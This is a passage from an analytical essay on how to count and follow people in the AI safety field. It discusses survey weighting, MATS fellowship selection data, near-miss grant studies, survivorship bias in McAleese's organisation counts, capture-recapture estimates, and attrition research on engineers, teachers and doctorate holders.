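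The calculation assumes that, within each group, people who answered have the same opinions as people who didn't. Suppose that among the 800 uninterested authors, 15% of those who are concerned respond, but only about 8% of the rest do. The surveyor would still see 80 respondents, 32 of them concerned, and so could not detect the difference from the data. But those 32 would represent 213 people (32/0.15) instead of 320. The true share would be (160 + 213) / 1,000, or 37%, and the weighted figure of 48% would be 11 points too high.

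The surveyor also has to know which group the non-respondents belong to. A questionnaire item about interest in safety doesn't help, because only respondents answer it. The surveyor could instead search every author's papers for safety topics before sending the invitations, or check who signed public letters. Weighting can't account for company staff who are not on the list, because no respondent represents them.

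Weighting also makes an estimate less precise, because a few people's answers count for a lot. The effective number of respondents is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / 8,667, or about 115, so the 140 respondents give about as much information as 115 equally weighted respondents would.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, used weights to check a large survey of scientists. They took 121,640 papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences and invited the scientists who wrote them to rate research ideas that AI had generated from their own work. 6,749 took part. Because the team had every paper, it could compare the respondents' subjects with those of everyone invited. The two distributions were very similar across 117 subjects, with a correlation of 0.98.

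The mix of subjects differed somewhat between the medical papers and the medical respondents. Cardiovascular medicine accounted for 11.35% of the papers but 7.82% of the respondents, so a simple correction by subject would count each of those respondents 11.35/7.82, or 1.45, times. Epidemiology accounted for 8.52% of the papers but 10.65% of the respondents, so each epidemiologist would count 0.8 times. Bao and colleagues estimated each scientist's probability of responding, reran their main analysis with the answers weighted by the inverse of that probability, and got much the same results.

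That is good evidence that differences in the characteristics they measured did not distort the analysis, but it is weaker evidence about attitudes. A cardiologist who dislikes AI may be less likely to spend 15 minutes rating its ideas than one who likes it, and weighting by subject does not correct for that difference. The check also concerned relationships, such as whether senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI's ideas. A survey's estimate of the share of researchers who hold an opinion can be wrong even when the relationships it finds are right.

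### Asking AI researchers whether they would switch

Surveys of authors can show what people who never entered AI safety believe, but they show little about whether those people would change fields. Vael Gates, then at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about this in early 2022. Most had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, in 2021. Gates went through arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, heard their objections, and asked about their interest in working on alignment.

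Five or six months later, Gates contacted them again. Of those who replied, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% said it had led them to do something new at work, which is a much smaller step than taking a job in AI safety. Surveys of whether researchers would consider alignment work therefore probably overstate how many would switch to it.

The interviews also changed the people Gates was studying. Someone who has spent an hour discussing the dangers of AI is no longer a typical researcher outside the field. An interviewer who wanted to measure how willing typical researchers are to switch would have to ask before making any argument, and again afterwards. A control group that received only the follow-up questions would show how many people had changed their minds or their work over those months anyway. Researchers who agree to a long conversation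 about AI are also probably more open to the subject than those who decline.

### Applicants whom fellowships reject

A programme's application records include people who wanted to enter the field and failed. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of about 5.5%.

Adding up the rejections from several programmes would overstate the number of people turned away, since many apply to more than one. If three fellowships each reject 2,000 people, the number of different people rejected could be between 2,000 and 6,000. Some of them will also have got into another programme or found a job in the field.

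*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS chose the 120. An AI model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. A model then scored the rest on research, technical and other skills, and the highest scorers applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked their applicants. Those at the top got offers, and those further down went on a waiting list.

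Many of the people MATS rejected were not new to the field. At least 1,235 applicants, more than ten times the number of offers, stated how long they had been involved in AI safety. The number of ways applicants had been involved, such as taking a course or joining a research programme, barely predicted whom mentors would rank. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had been involved in more ways than a randomly chosen unranked one about 52.5% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Rejected applicants had therefore been involved in about as many ways as successful ones.

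Applicants' opinions about AI risk better predicted whether mentors ranked them. MATS asked applicants to order a list of AI risks and scored how closely each answer matched a reference order. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the applicants who scored in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those who scored in the bottom fifth. The percentages for all five groups imply that mentors ranked about 190 people, 34% of them from the top fifth and 9% from the bottom fifth.

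A survey of MATS fellows would therefore probably find more agreement about which risks matter than a survey of applicants would. The ranking question may not have caused the difference, because applicants who know the field's usual views may also be better researchers. Most of the effect came from the early stages, and the score was less predictive among people who reached the last stage. MATS concluded that the question was worth keeping, and a colleague's memo argued for selecting more strongly on commitment to safety. If MATS does that, its fellows' opinions will represent applicants' opinions even less well.

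### Comparing people on either side of the line

A near-miss comparison estimates what a fellowship does for a career by comparing applicants who scored just above the acceptance line with those who scored just below it. If the last person accepted scored 71 and the first person rejected scored 70, they were probably about equally good, so a large difference in their later careers is likely to come from the decision itself. Comparing all accepted applicants with all rejected ones doesn't show the fellowship's effect, because the accepted ones were stronger to begin with.

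Wang, Jones and Wang used this method in *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019). They studied junior scientists who had applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for an R01, its main grant for independent research. Reviewers score the applications, and the NIH generally funds those that score better than a cut-off. The study compared 561 people who had narrowly won a grant with 623 who had narrowly missed one.

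A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's records. Some of the people who disappeared may have stayed in science by finding money elsewhere or moving abroad.

The near-misses who carried on published about as many papers over the following years as the narrow winners, but a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers.

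That could be survivorship bias. If rejection drives out the weakest scientists, the average of those who remain rises even if nobody improves. As a rough estimate of this effect, suppose everyone published the same number of papers and the weakest tenth of the winners produced none of the influential ones. Excluding them would raise the winners' figure from 13.3% to 13.3/0.9, or 14.8%, which is still below 16.1%.

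Wang, Jones and Wang tested the explanation more strictly by removing enough winners to match the extra losses among the near-misses. They chose the removals that would most improve the winners' record. The near-misses still did better, so the loss of weaker applicants doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The setback itself may have made some people work harder or choose better projects.

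The advantage seen after rejection applies only to people who persisted, and the same setback made others give up, so it doesn't show that a fellowship helps applicants by rejecting them. R01 applicants also already had research careers to return to. Someone whom MATS rejects may have a well-paid software job and no particular reason to try again, so the share who give up could be much higher than among R01 applicants.

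### What a fellowship would need to record

MATS already has much of what a near-miss study needs. Mentors ranked about 190 applicants and MATS made about 120 offers, so roughly 70 ranked applicants got no offer. However, each mentor or group of mentors made a separate list, so there is no single cutoff. A study would have to compare the last person on each list who got an offer with the first who didn't.

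The cutoff after the second stage is simpler because it depends mainly on a single score. But passing it only let applicants apply to mentors, and most of them never got an offer. Comparing applicants on either side of it would mostly measure the effect of reaching the last stage.

A fellowship would have to keep the original scores, rankings and offers, including any changes made by hand. The study should compare people by the first decision, whatever happened later, because some applicants turn down an offer and others come off the waiting list. Suppose 90% of those just above the line do the fellowship, and so do 30% of those just below it. Two years later 75% of the first group and 60% of the second work in AI safety. The difference of 15 points comes from a 60-point difference in who did the fellowship, so the estimated effect of doing it is

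(75% − 60%) / (90% − 30%) = 25 percentage points

This assumes that an offer affects people's careers only by getting them into the fellowship. If a rejection also discourages people from applying elsewhere, part of the 25 points comes from that discouragement.

The records also need to describe applicants' previous experience accurately. A fault in the 2026 MATS form swapped two sets of follow-up questions, so many people who said they had done a research programme were asked about courses, and vice versa. MATS considers those details unreliable. The number of people who reached the last stage is also unclear, since the description gives a figure of about 600 but the analysis includes 791 from one research track alone.

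The fellowship would need to get applicants' permission, when they apply, to contact them again or look up their careers. It should then collect the same information in the same way from accepted and rejected applicants. Rejected applicants have less reason to answer a survey from the programme that rejected them, so it would help to pay them or to have an outside researcher look up everyone's job from public sources.

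One cohort would probably be too small. If there were 60 people on each side of the line, and 80% of one group and 60% of the other were still in the field, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 16 points. Five cohorts of the same size would reduce the margin to about 7 points. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so it could collect five in under two years, but it would have to wait longer to find out who stayed.

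## Counting the field from organisations known today

Lists of staff, authors and alumni each cover part of AI safety, but none shows how large the whole field is. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates its size by listing the organisations in it. The total is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, with two people working half time counted as one. A curve fitted to the figures for 2010 to 2025 shows technical staff growing by 21% a year and technical organisations by 24%.

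McAleese searched for organisations with Google and with Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, and then visited their websites. McAleese guessed each staff figure from the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work. The first version of the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. After a reader noticed, McAleese replaced the two rows with one row of 30, and the number of active technical FTEs fell from 620 to 604.

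People who knew the organisations disputed other figures. The table gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 technical FTEs, but someone who worked there estimated 18. The non-technical table gives Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25, but a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Errors like these partly cancel out in a total, but errors in the history of the field may not, because some of them shift the count for every past year in the same direction.

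### Closed organisations that nobody remembers

The technical table has about 70 entries, and only three have a closing date, all in 2024. They are Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at New York University, and MIRI, which appears again in the non-technical table as an advocacy group founded in 2024. According to the table, no technical safety organisation closed between 2010 and 2023, which is hard to believe of a field with so many tiny groups funded by short grants. The non-technical table has no column for closures.

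Suppose that 20 organisations existed in 2018 and that 8 of them have since closed and left no trace. A list made in 2025 would include 70 open organisations, 12 of them founded in 2018 or earlier. (McAleese's table has 13 that old.) Based on this list, the field would appear to have grown from 12 organisations to 70 in seven years, or 29% a year, when it actually grew from 20 to 70, or 20% a year.

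McAleese's 2022 post *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* provides a rough check on whether so many closures are realistic. It listed 21 technical organisations and research groups. The 2025 table marks three of them as closed and omits a fourth, Encultured AI, which may have closed, changed its work or been overlooked. If Encultured AI stopped doing safety research, 4 of the 21 were gone within three years, or about 7% a year. At that rate, 40% of organisations would disappear in seven years, the same share as in the example.

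All three closed organisations in the 2025 table were already on McAleese's 2022 list. This suggests that the table includes closed organisations mainly when they were well known or McAleese had recorded them while they were open.

If a share c of organisations closes every year and the list omits all of them, then

1 + measured growth = (1 + true growth) / (1 − c)

With measured growth of 24% and an annual closure rate c of 7%, true growth is 1.24 × 0.93 − 1, or about 15%. This figure is only an illustration, because four closures among 21 organisations would be unsurprising even if the real closure rate were as low as 2% or as high as 16% a year. The groups on the 2022 list were also the easiest to find at the time, and more obscure ones may well close more often.

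### What mutual funds show about forgotten failures

Finance researchers have measured this kind of error in mutual funds. Companies tend to close funds that perform badly or merge them into others, so the average past return of the funds still open is higher than the average for all funds that existed.

Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided the problem by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976, including those that later disappeared. When a fund merged with another, they used the terms of the merger to work out its return. They could then compare the survivors with the whole original group.

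Studies of mutual funds found that looking only at surviving funds exaggerated annual performance by between zero and two percentage points, according to *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997). Carhart cites estimates of 1.4 points by Malkiel and 0.8 points by Brown and Goetzmann. If funds really earned 8% a year, $1,000 would grow to $2,159 in ten years, but with an annual error of 1.4 points, the survivors' record would suggest $2,456.

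Survivorship bias is larger in longer histories. A later article with the same title, *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), found that the bias rose from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. McAleese's history of AI safety goes back 15 years, and forgotten closures are likely to distort its earliest figures most.

Elton and colleagues took their funds from a directory published in 1977, before anyone knew which would last. AI safety has no such directory, but a researcher could put together something similar from old records:

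- **Archived web pages.** The Internet Archive keeps old copies of team pages, which show who worked at an organisation in 2019, say. Links on those pages can lead to groups that have since vanished.
- **Grant records.** These are closest to the 1977 directory, because a funder records a grant before knowing whether the recipient will succeed. They miss organisations that lived on investment or sales.
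- **Company filings.** British companies file the dates on which they form and dissolve, and their accounts give an average number of employees. Larger American non-profits report their headcount on their tax returns. But these figures include staff who don't work on safety, and a university group or a team inside an AI company files nothing of its own.

*Map of AI Safety v2* describes an online map of the field that includes a "graveyard" for discontinued projects. The first version appeared in 2023, so a project that ended before then is listed there only if somebody remembered to add it.

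### Giving past years today's staff

McAleese's history also makes growth look slower than it was, because the 2025 post applies a single staff figure for each organisation to every year since the organisation began. Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in the table, so the history shows 30 in 2010, when the company had just started. For 2015, the history shows about 50 technical FTEs in the whole field. A reader who had been around at the time remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that the estimate of 50 was too high.

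McAleese suggested that it might be more realistic to assume that each organisation starts with one FTE and grows in a straight line to its present size. Applying that rule to the 2025 table gives about 25 FTEs for 2015, which fits the reader's memory much better. The choice has a large effect on growth:

| Assumption about past staff | Technical FTEs in 2016 | Active technical FTEs in 2025 | Growth per year |
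|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same as today | 108 | 604 | 21% |
| Straight-line growth from one FTE | 34 | 604 | 38% |

The second figure is probably too high because, as McAleese pointed out, some organisations grow quickly at first and then stay the same size. It also leaves out organisations that closed and have been forgotten. If 7% of organisations closed each year and were as large as the rest, true growth would be about 28%. The forgotten ones were probably smaller than average, so leaving them out would affect estimates of staff less than estimates of the number of organisations.

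The published 21% could therefore be too low even though the table omits failures. Correcting only one of the two problems might make the estimate less accurate.

### Whether the field beat the 2022 forecast

In 2022 McAleese estimated that the field had 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, and rounded these figures to 300 and 100. Extending the 2022 model to 2025 gives 484 technical FTEs. The new count of 604 is 25% above that forecast. McAleese gives the gap as about 20% because he divides it by 604 instead of 484.

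The field appears to have grown faster than expected, but McAleese's list also became more complete. The 604 FTEs divide as follows:

| Where they worked in 2025 | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Organisations named on the 2022 technical list | 223 |
| Entries that date from 2022 or earlier but were not named on that list | 143 |
| Organisations founded after 2022 | 238 |

Without the 143 in the middle row, the total would be 461, slightly below the forecast. The 143 include the staff of MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety and several university groups, all of which already existed in 2022.

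The 2022 count included about 80 people who posted on a research forum but worked at none of the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, doctoral students and MATS fellows. The 2025 table has no row for such people, although it lists two individuals by name. Each count includes people the other would have left out, so comparing them can't show whether the forecast was too low.

One reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had gone up between the two posts, and suggested that each new count adds people who have been doing the work for years, so the current total might also be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese answered that the new list had more organisations, and that a change in how he assigned past staff had also raised the earlier figures. Both explanations are right, but only the longer list gives any reason to think that the 2025 total is too low.

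### Safety researchers outside safety organisations

The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected, more fundamentally, that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and presented the result as the number of people working on AI safety. The count left out people who do safety work under another name, especially at universities, and the list seemed to omit many Chinese groups. Some staff at safety organisations do other work, but the researcher expected the omissions to matter more.

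McAleese agreed that the figure was a proxy and said it would leave out, for example, someone who splits their time between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and developing alignment methods. McAleese considered adding an "other" category. The researcher replied that the count also misses people who work on safety full time under another name.

Conference papers suggest that a large and growing group of AI safety researchers has no link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. In 2019, three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted nine AI safety papers, five of which had such a link. In 2026, only about 150 of the 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML had one. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, and an AI model decided which papers were about safety, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the drop in the share of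 linked papers. Counting only the staff of safety organisations could therefore miss most of the recent growth in academic safety research.

Counts of safety staff at AI companies also differ widely. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported in 2026 that the business intelligence firm Glass.ai had searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with 40 in McAleese's technical table a few months earlier. Growth of 21% a year can't explain that gap, so most of it must come from different definitions and methods. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security work and fellows on temporary contracts. Anthropic still said 119 was much too low, but declined to give its own figure.

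### Estimating the missing people from two lists

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch some more and see how many have marks. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, capture-recapture, also works with lists of people.

Suppose one list of AI safety researchers, taken from staff pages, has 600 names. Another, taken from papers, has 400, and 150 people are on both. The first list contains 150 of the 400 people on the second, or 37.5%. If it also contains 37.5% of everyone in the field, the field has 600/0.375 people, or 1,600. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both,

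estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m = 600 × 400 / 150 = 1,600

The two lists together name 850 different people, so the estimate implies that another 750 are on neither. The total has a margin of error of about 175 from chance alone. The result is a number of people, so it isn't directly comparable with McAleese's FTEs.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists describe the same group of people at the same time. If one list is two years older, people who joined or left in between reduce the overlap and make the total too high.
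- Everyone on the lists belongs to the target population. A product engineer whom a staff page wrongly describes as a safety researcher adds to one list and will seldom be on the other.
- The researcher recognises the same person on both lists. If different spellings hide 15 of the 150 matches, the estimate rises from 1,600 to about 1,780.
- Being on one list doesn't affect a person's chance of being on the other, and on at least one of the lists everyone has the same chance of appearing.

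The last assumption is the least plausible in AI safety. A researcher at a famous organisation is more likely than others to have a staff page, publish, attend conferences and be known to whoever makes the list.

Suppose the field really has 1,600 people, of whom 400 are well connected and 1,200 are not. The lists again have 600 and 400 names, but both favour the well connected:

| Group | True number | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
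|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 400 | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| Others | 1,200 | 300 | 160 | 40 |
| Total | 1,600 | 600 | 400 | 220 |

The estimate is now 600 × 400 / 220, or about 1,090, which is more than 500 too low. The lists overlap heavily because prominent people are more likely to appear on both, which makes each list look more complete than it is.

McAleese's 2022 technical list names 21 organisations, and 20 of them are among the 40 entries in the 2025 table that already existed in 2022. The formula gives 21 × 40 / 20 = 42 organisations in 2022, only one more than the 41 that the lists name between them. This doesn't show that the lists missed almost nothing, because the same person made both and presumably started the second from the first.

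A researcher who can tell the groups apart can remove the error by estimating each one separately. For the well connected, 300 × 240 / 180 gives 400, and for the others, 300 × 160 / 40 gives 1,200. In practice, "well connected" would have to be defined by something visible on both lists, such as employer type or years since first publication. Comparing the lists can't detect people who had no chance of being on either, such as members of a safety team whose company keeps their names secret and doesn't let them publish.

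## Engineers, teachers and scientists followed after they leave

Even a complete list of the people working in AI safety today would omit those who started and then left. Researchers who study engineers, teachers and scientists start from a record made earlier, when people earned a degree, held a job or published a first paper. People who later leave the profession are still on that record, so researchers can invite them to take a survey or look them up.

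### Women with engineering degrees

In 2009 Nadya Fouad and Romila Singh of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee surveyed American women with a bachelor's degree in engineering, whether or not they had ever worked as engineers. *Stemming the Tide* (Fouad and Singh, 2014) explains that the researchers looked for universities that trained many women engineers or many engineers from ethnic minorities. They asked 70 universities for help reaching former students, and 30 agreed. Some gave them addresses, and at others the alumni office sent the survey link itself.

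*Women's Reasons for Leaving the Engineering Field* (2017), a later analysis of the same survey, reports that of the 5,562 women who took part, 3,324 (60%) were still working as engineers, 1,464 had left, and 554 had never entered the profession. These groups add up to 5,342, which leaves 220 women unaccounted for. The 2014 article gives a lower number of women who had left, 1,365.

The trade magazine ENR reported that nearly 40% of the women surveyed had quit engineering or never entered it. That figure is correct for the respondents but isn't a reliable estimate for all women with engineering degrees. Women forwarded the survey link to friends and co-workers, and others heard about the study in the media, so graduates of another 200 universities also responded and the response rate can't be calculated. Because an engineer's co-workers are often engineers too, the forwarding probably brought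 in more women who had stayed in engineering than women who had left.

Among respondents, 3,324 women were still engineers and 2,018 were not, so the odds of still being an engineer were 1.65. If women still in engineering were 1.65 times as likely to take part as the others, the true share still in engineering was only 50%. Earlier research that Fouad and Singh cite also found that about half of women with engineering degrees leave the field.

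The 40% figure also combines women who had graduated a year or two before the survey with women who had graduated more than 25 years before it, so it depends on how many graduated recently. The same is true of any single figure for all alumni of AI safety fellowships.

### What a survey of working engineers would have missed

Fouad and Singh's comparison of women who stayed in engineering with women who left is more reliable than their percentages. They gave the full questionnaire to women still in engineering and to the 279 who had left within the past five years, because those who left earlier might not remember their jobs accurately. The other women answered a shorter version.

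The working engineers reported many problems, including unclear roles, conflicting demands and too much work, but the women who had recently left reported these no more than those who stayed. The leavers did report more condescending treatment, more undermining by supervisors, less support from supervisors and colleagues, and fewer chances of training and promotion. Someone who surveyed only the working engineers could easily have concluded that unclear roles, conflicting demands and too much work drive women out.

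A survey of only working engineers could also have led to the wrong advice about benefits such as part-time work and paid leave. Engineers who stayed reported having fewer of these benefits available than those who left, so an employer who heard only from stayers might have decided to add more. But stayers were more likely to have used the benefits they had, so offering benefits may matter less than having managers who let people use them.

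Fouad and Singh found no significant difference between women who stayed in engineering and women who left in their confidence about engineering tasks, office politics or combining work with family. This does not support the common assumption that women leave because they lack confidence. With only 279 recent leavers, however, the survey could have missed a small difference. On a yes-or-no question that half the women answered yes, a gap of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

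They found no significant difference in interests either, which seems to conflict with the reasons that leavers gave. *Women's Reasons for Leaving the Engineering Field* reports that the most common reason was trouble balancing work and family (16%), followed by lost interest in the work (12%), too few chances of promotion (11%) and dislike of the tasks (9%). But those figures cover all 1,464 leavers, about four-fifths of whom had left at least five years earlier. And if only 12% of leavers lost interest, the average for leavers might hardly differ from the average for stayers.

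The same paper sorted 1,863 written comments by subject. The largest group, 699 comments, concerned pay, job security, working conditions and similar needs. The questionnaire asked women why women leave, as well as about their own experiences, so some comments are about other people. The counts of comments can't be converted into shares of leavers, and the same limit applies to what informants told Ben West about why people leave effective altruism.

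Many of the women had also left engineering for more senior jobs. More than half of the recent leavers held management or executive positions, while 16% of current engineers were in executive positions. A woman who went from designing bridges to running the firm that builds them might say she had left engineering. Similarly, a researcher who becomes head of an AI safety non-profit stops doing research but stays in the field.

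AI safety has no standard degree, so no university could supply an equivalent list. The admission lists of fellowships come closest. The enrolment list of an introductory course would include more people who never entered the field, but many of them may only have been curious. A list of machine-learning graduates would include people whom companies hired directly into safety jobs, but finding them this way would be very inefficient. If one graduate in a hundred goes into AI safety, a researcher would have to contact 10,000 to reach 100 entrants.

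### Teachers a year later

A survey can also start from people's jobs. The US Teacher Follow-up Survey follows teachers who took part in a national survey the previous school year. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Follow-up Surveys to the 2023-24 National Teacher and Principal Survey (NTPS)* describes the 2024–25 round, which covers some of the teachers who answered in 2023–24. Schools first report whether each teacher is still there, has moved to another school or has left teaching. The center then uses one questionnaire for former teachers and another for current ones.

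The school's form is valuable because it covers teachers who never answer the second questionnaire. Suppose that, of 1,000 teachers, 920 are still teaching and 80 have left. If 80% of current teachers answer but only half of the leavers do, the respondents will include 736 current teachers and 40 leavers, so leavers will seem to be about 5% of the total instead of 8%. The agency can correct this by counting each leaver who answered as 80/40, or 2, people, and each current teacher who answered as 920/736, or 1.25. Without the form, the agency would not know that leavers were less likely to answer.

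The form can't correct for teachers who ignored the first survey. Someone already planning to quit may not have filled it in, and would then be excluded from the follow-up.

The latest published results from the National Center for Education Statistics' follow-up survey of teachers are for 2021–22. That year, 84% of public school teachers stayed at the same school from the year before, 8% moved to another school and 8% left the profession (National Center for Education Statistics, 2023). Education Next's *Are Teachers Abandoning Teaching?* combined 2015 to 2024 data from a different federal survey and found that 7.6% of teachers leave the profession in a year. CSBA's *Survey provides national snapshot of teacher attrition* reports that the most common reason among leavers in the follow-up survey was retirement, at only 16%, followed by health or child care at 15%.

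The first survey reaches only people who are teaching at the time, just as most surveys of AI safety reach only current staff, but the agency then finds out what happens to the teachers next. In the earlier example of a field that 100 people enter every year, half for one year and half for nine, a survey on one date finds 500 people. A year later, 100 of them will have left, made up of the 50 short-stayers and the 50 long-stayers who were in their ninth year. The overall rate of leaving is 20%, but among the 100 newest people it is 50%. A follow-up that separates people by experience would therefore show the high rate of leaving in the first year, even though short-stayers were only a tenth of the people surveyed.

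A yearly follow-up would still miss anyone who arrived after the first survey and left before the second. There may be few such people in teaching, where most contracts follow the school year. But AI safety has fellowships that last only three months, so a person's entire time in the field could fall between surveys.

### Plans to leave, and departures between surveys

More recent surveys of teachers measure plans to leave rather than departures. *More Teachers Name Classroom Management as a Job Stress Than Low Pay* (Sparks, 2026) reported that 18% of teachers planned to leave at the end of the school year, based on a survey of 829 teachers by the research organisation RAND. The survey does not track how many actually leave.

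RAND's question is about leaving a job, which includes moving to a different school. In 2021, 8% of teachers left the profession and another 8% changed schools. The total, 16%, is close to RAND's 18%, although the surveys are five years apart. Comparing the 18% only with the 8% who left the profession therefore does not show that most teachers who plan to leave never do.

Even if the totals matched exactly, the people who planned to leave might not be the people who left. Suppose 18 of 100 teachers plan to leave and 16 do. If only 10 of those 16 had planned to, then 8 teachers who planned to leave stayed, and 6 left without having planned to. Researchers can find this out only by following up with the same people. In Spencer Greenberg's survey, 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but nobody knows how many of them later did.

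State employment records provide figures every year, but they don't always show where people went. Education Week's *Where Do Teachers Who Leave Their Job Go?* (2026) describes an analysis of records from six states by the consulting group ERS. Annual turnover fell from 20% in 2021–22 to 16% in 2024–25. About four in ten of the teachers counted as turnover had left the state or the profession, and the records don't seem to distinguish between the two. Many others had only changed roles within their school or district, as special education teachers often do when they move to general classes.

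ERS counts these role changes as turnover, while a survey of the whole profession would count the same people as having stayed. The opposite problem arises in AI safety when a researcher moves to a product team at the same company. The company records no departure, but the field may have lost a safety researcher.

The state records also show that the national survey, because it runs so rarely, missed a peak in teacher departures. It measured the year before, finding that 8% of teachers left between 2020–21 and 2021–22, the same rate as nearly a decade earlier. Chalkbeat's *Teacher turnover stayed elevated for years after the pandemic*, which covers 21 states, found that departures peaked in 2022 and typically stayed high for the next couple of years. AI safety changes faster than teaching, so a follow-up every few years could easily miss a year when a large funder withdrew or a company closed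 a team.

A long-running survey also depends on the people who run it. *No One to Hand It To* (Grim, Snyder and Arora, 2026) reports a survey of people who had left the National Center for Education Statistics. Respondents wanted people to understand that the loss of staff had ended some surveys and threatened the quality of those that continue. Former employees have a reason to stress how much they mattered, and several respondents were staff of the organisation behind the study. But former employees also know best which tasks nobody has taken over.

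For AI safety, last year's staff list could replace the first teacher survey, and employers could report who was still there. Small non-profits might agree to this, but the AI companies probably wouldn't, given that Anthropic has declined even to say how many safety staff it has. For independent researchers, the closest equivalent to a school is the funder, which knows whether it renewed a grant but may not know whether the researcher found money elsewhere. Researchers living on savings have no employer or funder to report on them.

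### Doctorate holders, whatever their job

The US Survey of Doctorate Recipients follows people for much longer. It covers everyone under 76 with a research doctorate in science, engineering or health from an American university, about 1.2 million people. A physicist who becomes a banker or moves to Germany stays in the survey.

The list of names comes from a yearly census of new doctorates, so it is a nearly complete record of entrants. The census counted 58,131 new doctorates across all subjects in the academic year 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which runs both the census and the follow-up survey.

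The 2023 round of the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Survey of Doctorate Recipients (SDR)* sampled 125,262 people and had a response rate of 65%. The survey follows the same panel every two years. Each round, the agency adds about 10,000 people who have graduated since the last one, because the panel would otherwise contain fewer and fewer young scientists.

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics sampled about 9.8% of people who had graduated by 2013 and 11.7% of those who had graduated in 2018 or 2019 for its 2021 round, based on numbers in its *SDR 2021 OMB Supporting Statement Part B* (2021). Before any other adjustment, each older graduate in the sample therefore represents about 10.2 people and each recent one about 8.5. Without weighting, the results would lean slightly towards recent graduates.

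An AI safety panel would need new members much more urgently. People who earned doctorates in 2018 and 2019 made up about 7% of the population for the 2021 survey. If AI safety grows by 21% a year, as Stephen McAleese estimated for technical staff, the field will be 46% larger after two years. A panel that added nobody in that time would miss at least 32% of the field, and more if anyone had left the field.

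The agency also drops some people who repeatedly fail to answer. For the 2023 round, it removed those who had joined as new graduates in 2017 and had ignored three surveys in a row. This saves effort but raises the response rate. For example, if 650 of 1,000 people answer, the rate is 65%, but removing 150 who never answer raises it to 76%. The reported 2023 rate of 65% is therefore probably higher than the rate among everyone the agency originally chose.

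Degree records include the subject, year of graduation and citizenship of people who don't reply, and the agency uses this information in its weighting. It can't weight by current job because it doesn't know what jobs the non-respondents have. If people outside research are less likely to answer than researchers with similar degrees, the results will still overstate how many doctorate holders work in research.

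Because the panel includes people in every kind of job, researchers don't have to decide in advance who counts as having left. One study can treat a chemist who manages a laboratory as still in science, while another counts only people who do experiments. This would be very useful in AI safety, where people disagree about whether a security engineer or a policy adviser belongs to the field. Inviting only people with "safety" in their job titles fixes the definition before the survey begins.

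The doctorate survey includes some AI safety researchers, but far too few to study. If 300 people in the field had American doctorates, a sample of one in ten would contain about 30 of them, and about 20 would answer. The survey also leaves out everyone who has no doctorate or earned one abroad. AI safety has no census of entrants from which to draw a larger sample.

### Scientists who stop publishing

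Researchers can follow people through their publications instead of surveying them. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, used the Scopus database of academic papers to track two cohorts of scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries, 142,776 who first published in 2000 and 232,843 who first published in 2010. Kwiek and Szymula counted someone as leaving science in the year after their last paper. They treated anyone who had published in 2019 or later as censored, because that person might still be active.

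Combining their figures for men and women gives these shares of scientists who had stopped publishing:

| Years since first paper | First published in 2000 | First published in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 36% |
| 9 | 45% | 58% |
| 10 | 48% | Not available |
| 19 | 68% | Not available |

The figures for the later cohort end at nine years because the study stopped counting departures after 2019. Among those who started in 2000, 51% of women and 46% of men had stopped after ten years, but in the 2010 cohort there was almost no difference between women and men after nine. Kwiek and Szymula warn that findings about older cohorts may not apply to younger ones. The AI safety field was much smaller in 2018 than it is now, so people who entered then may have had very different chances of staying from people who enter now.

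The study includes only people with at least two papers, which makes early departures look rarer than they are. Someone who published once in 2000 and then left is missing. If such people had been a quarter of all beginners, and all of them had left within five years, the share gone by then would be about 48% (0.75 × 30% + 25%) rather than 30%. Most people had to stay long enough to write a second paper before they could be in the data, yet the study counts them from their first. Adding people from current staff pages to a cohort as if a researcher had followed them from the start is the same error.

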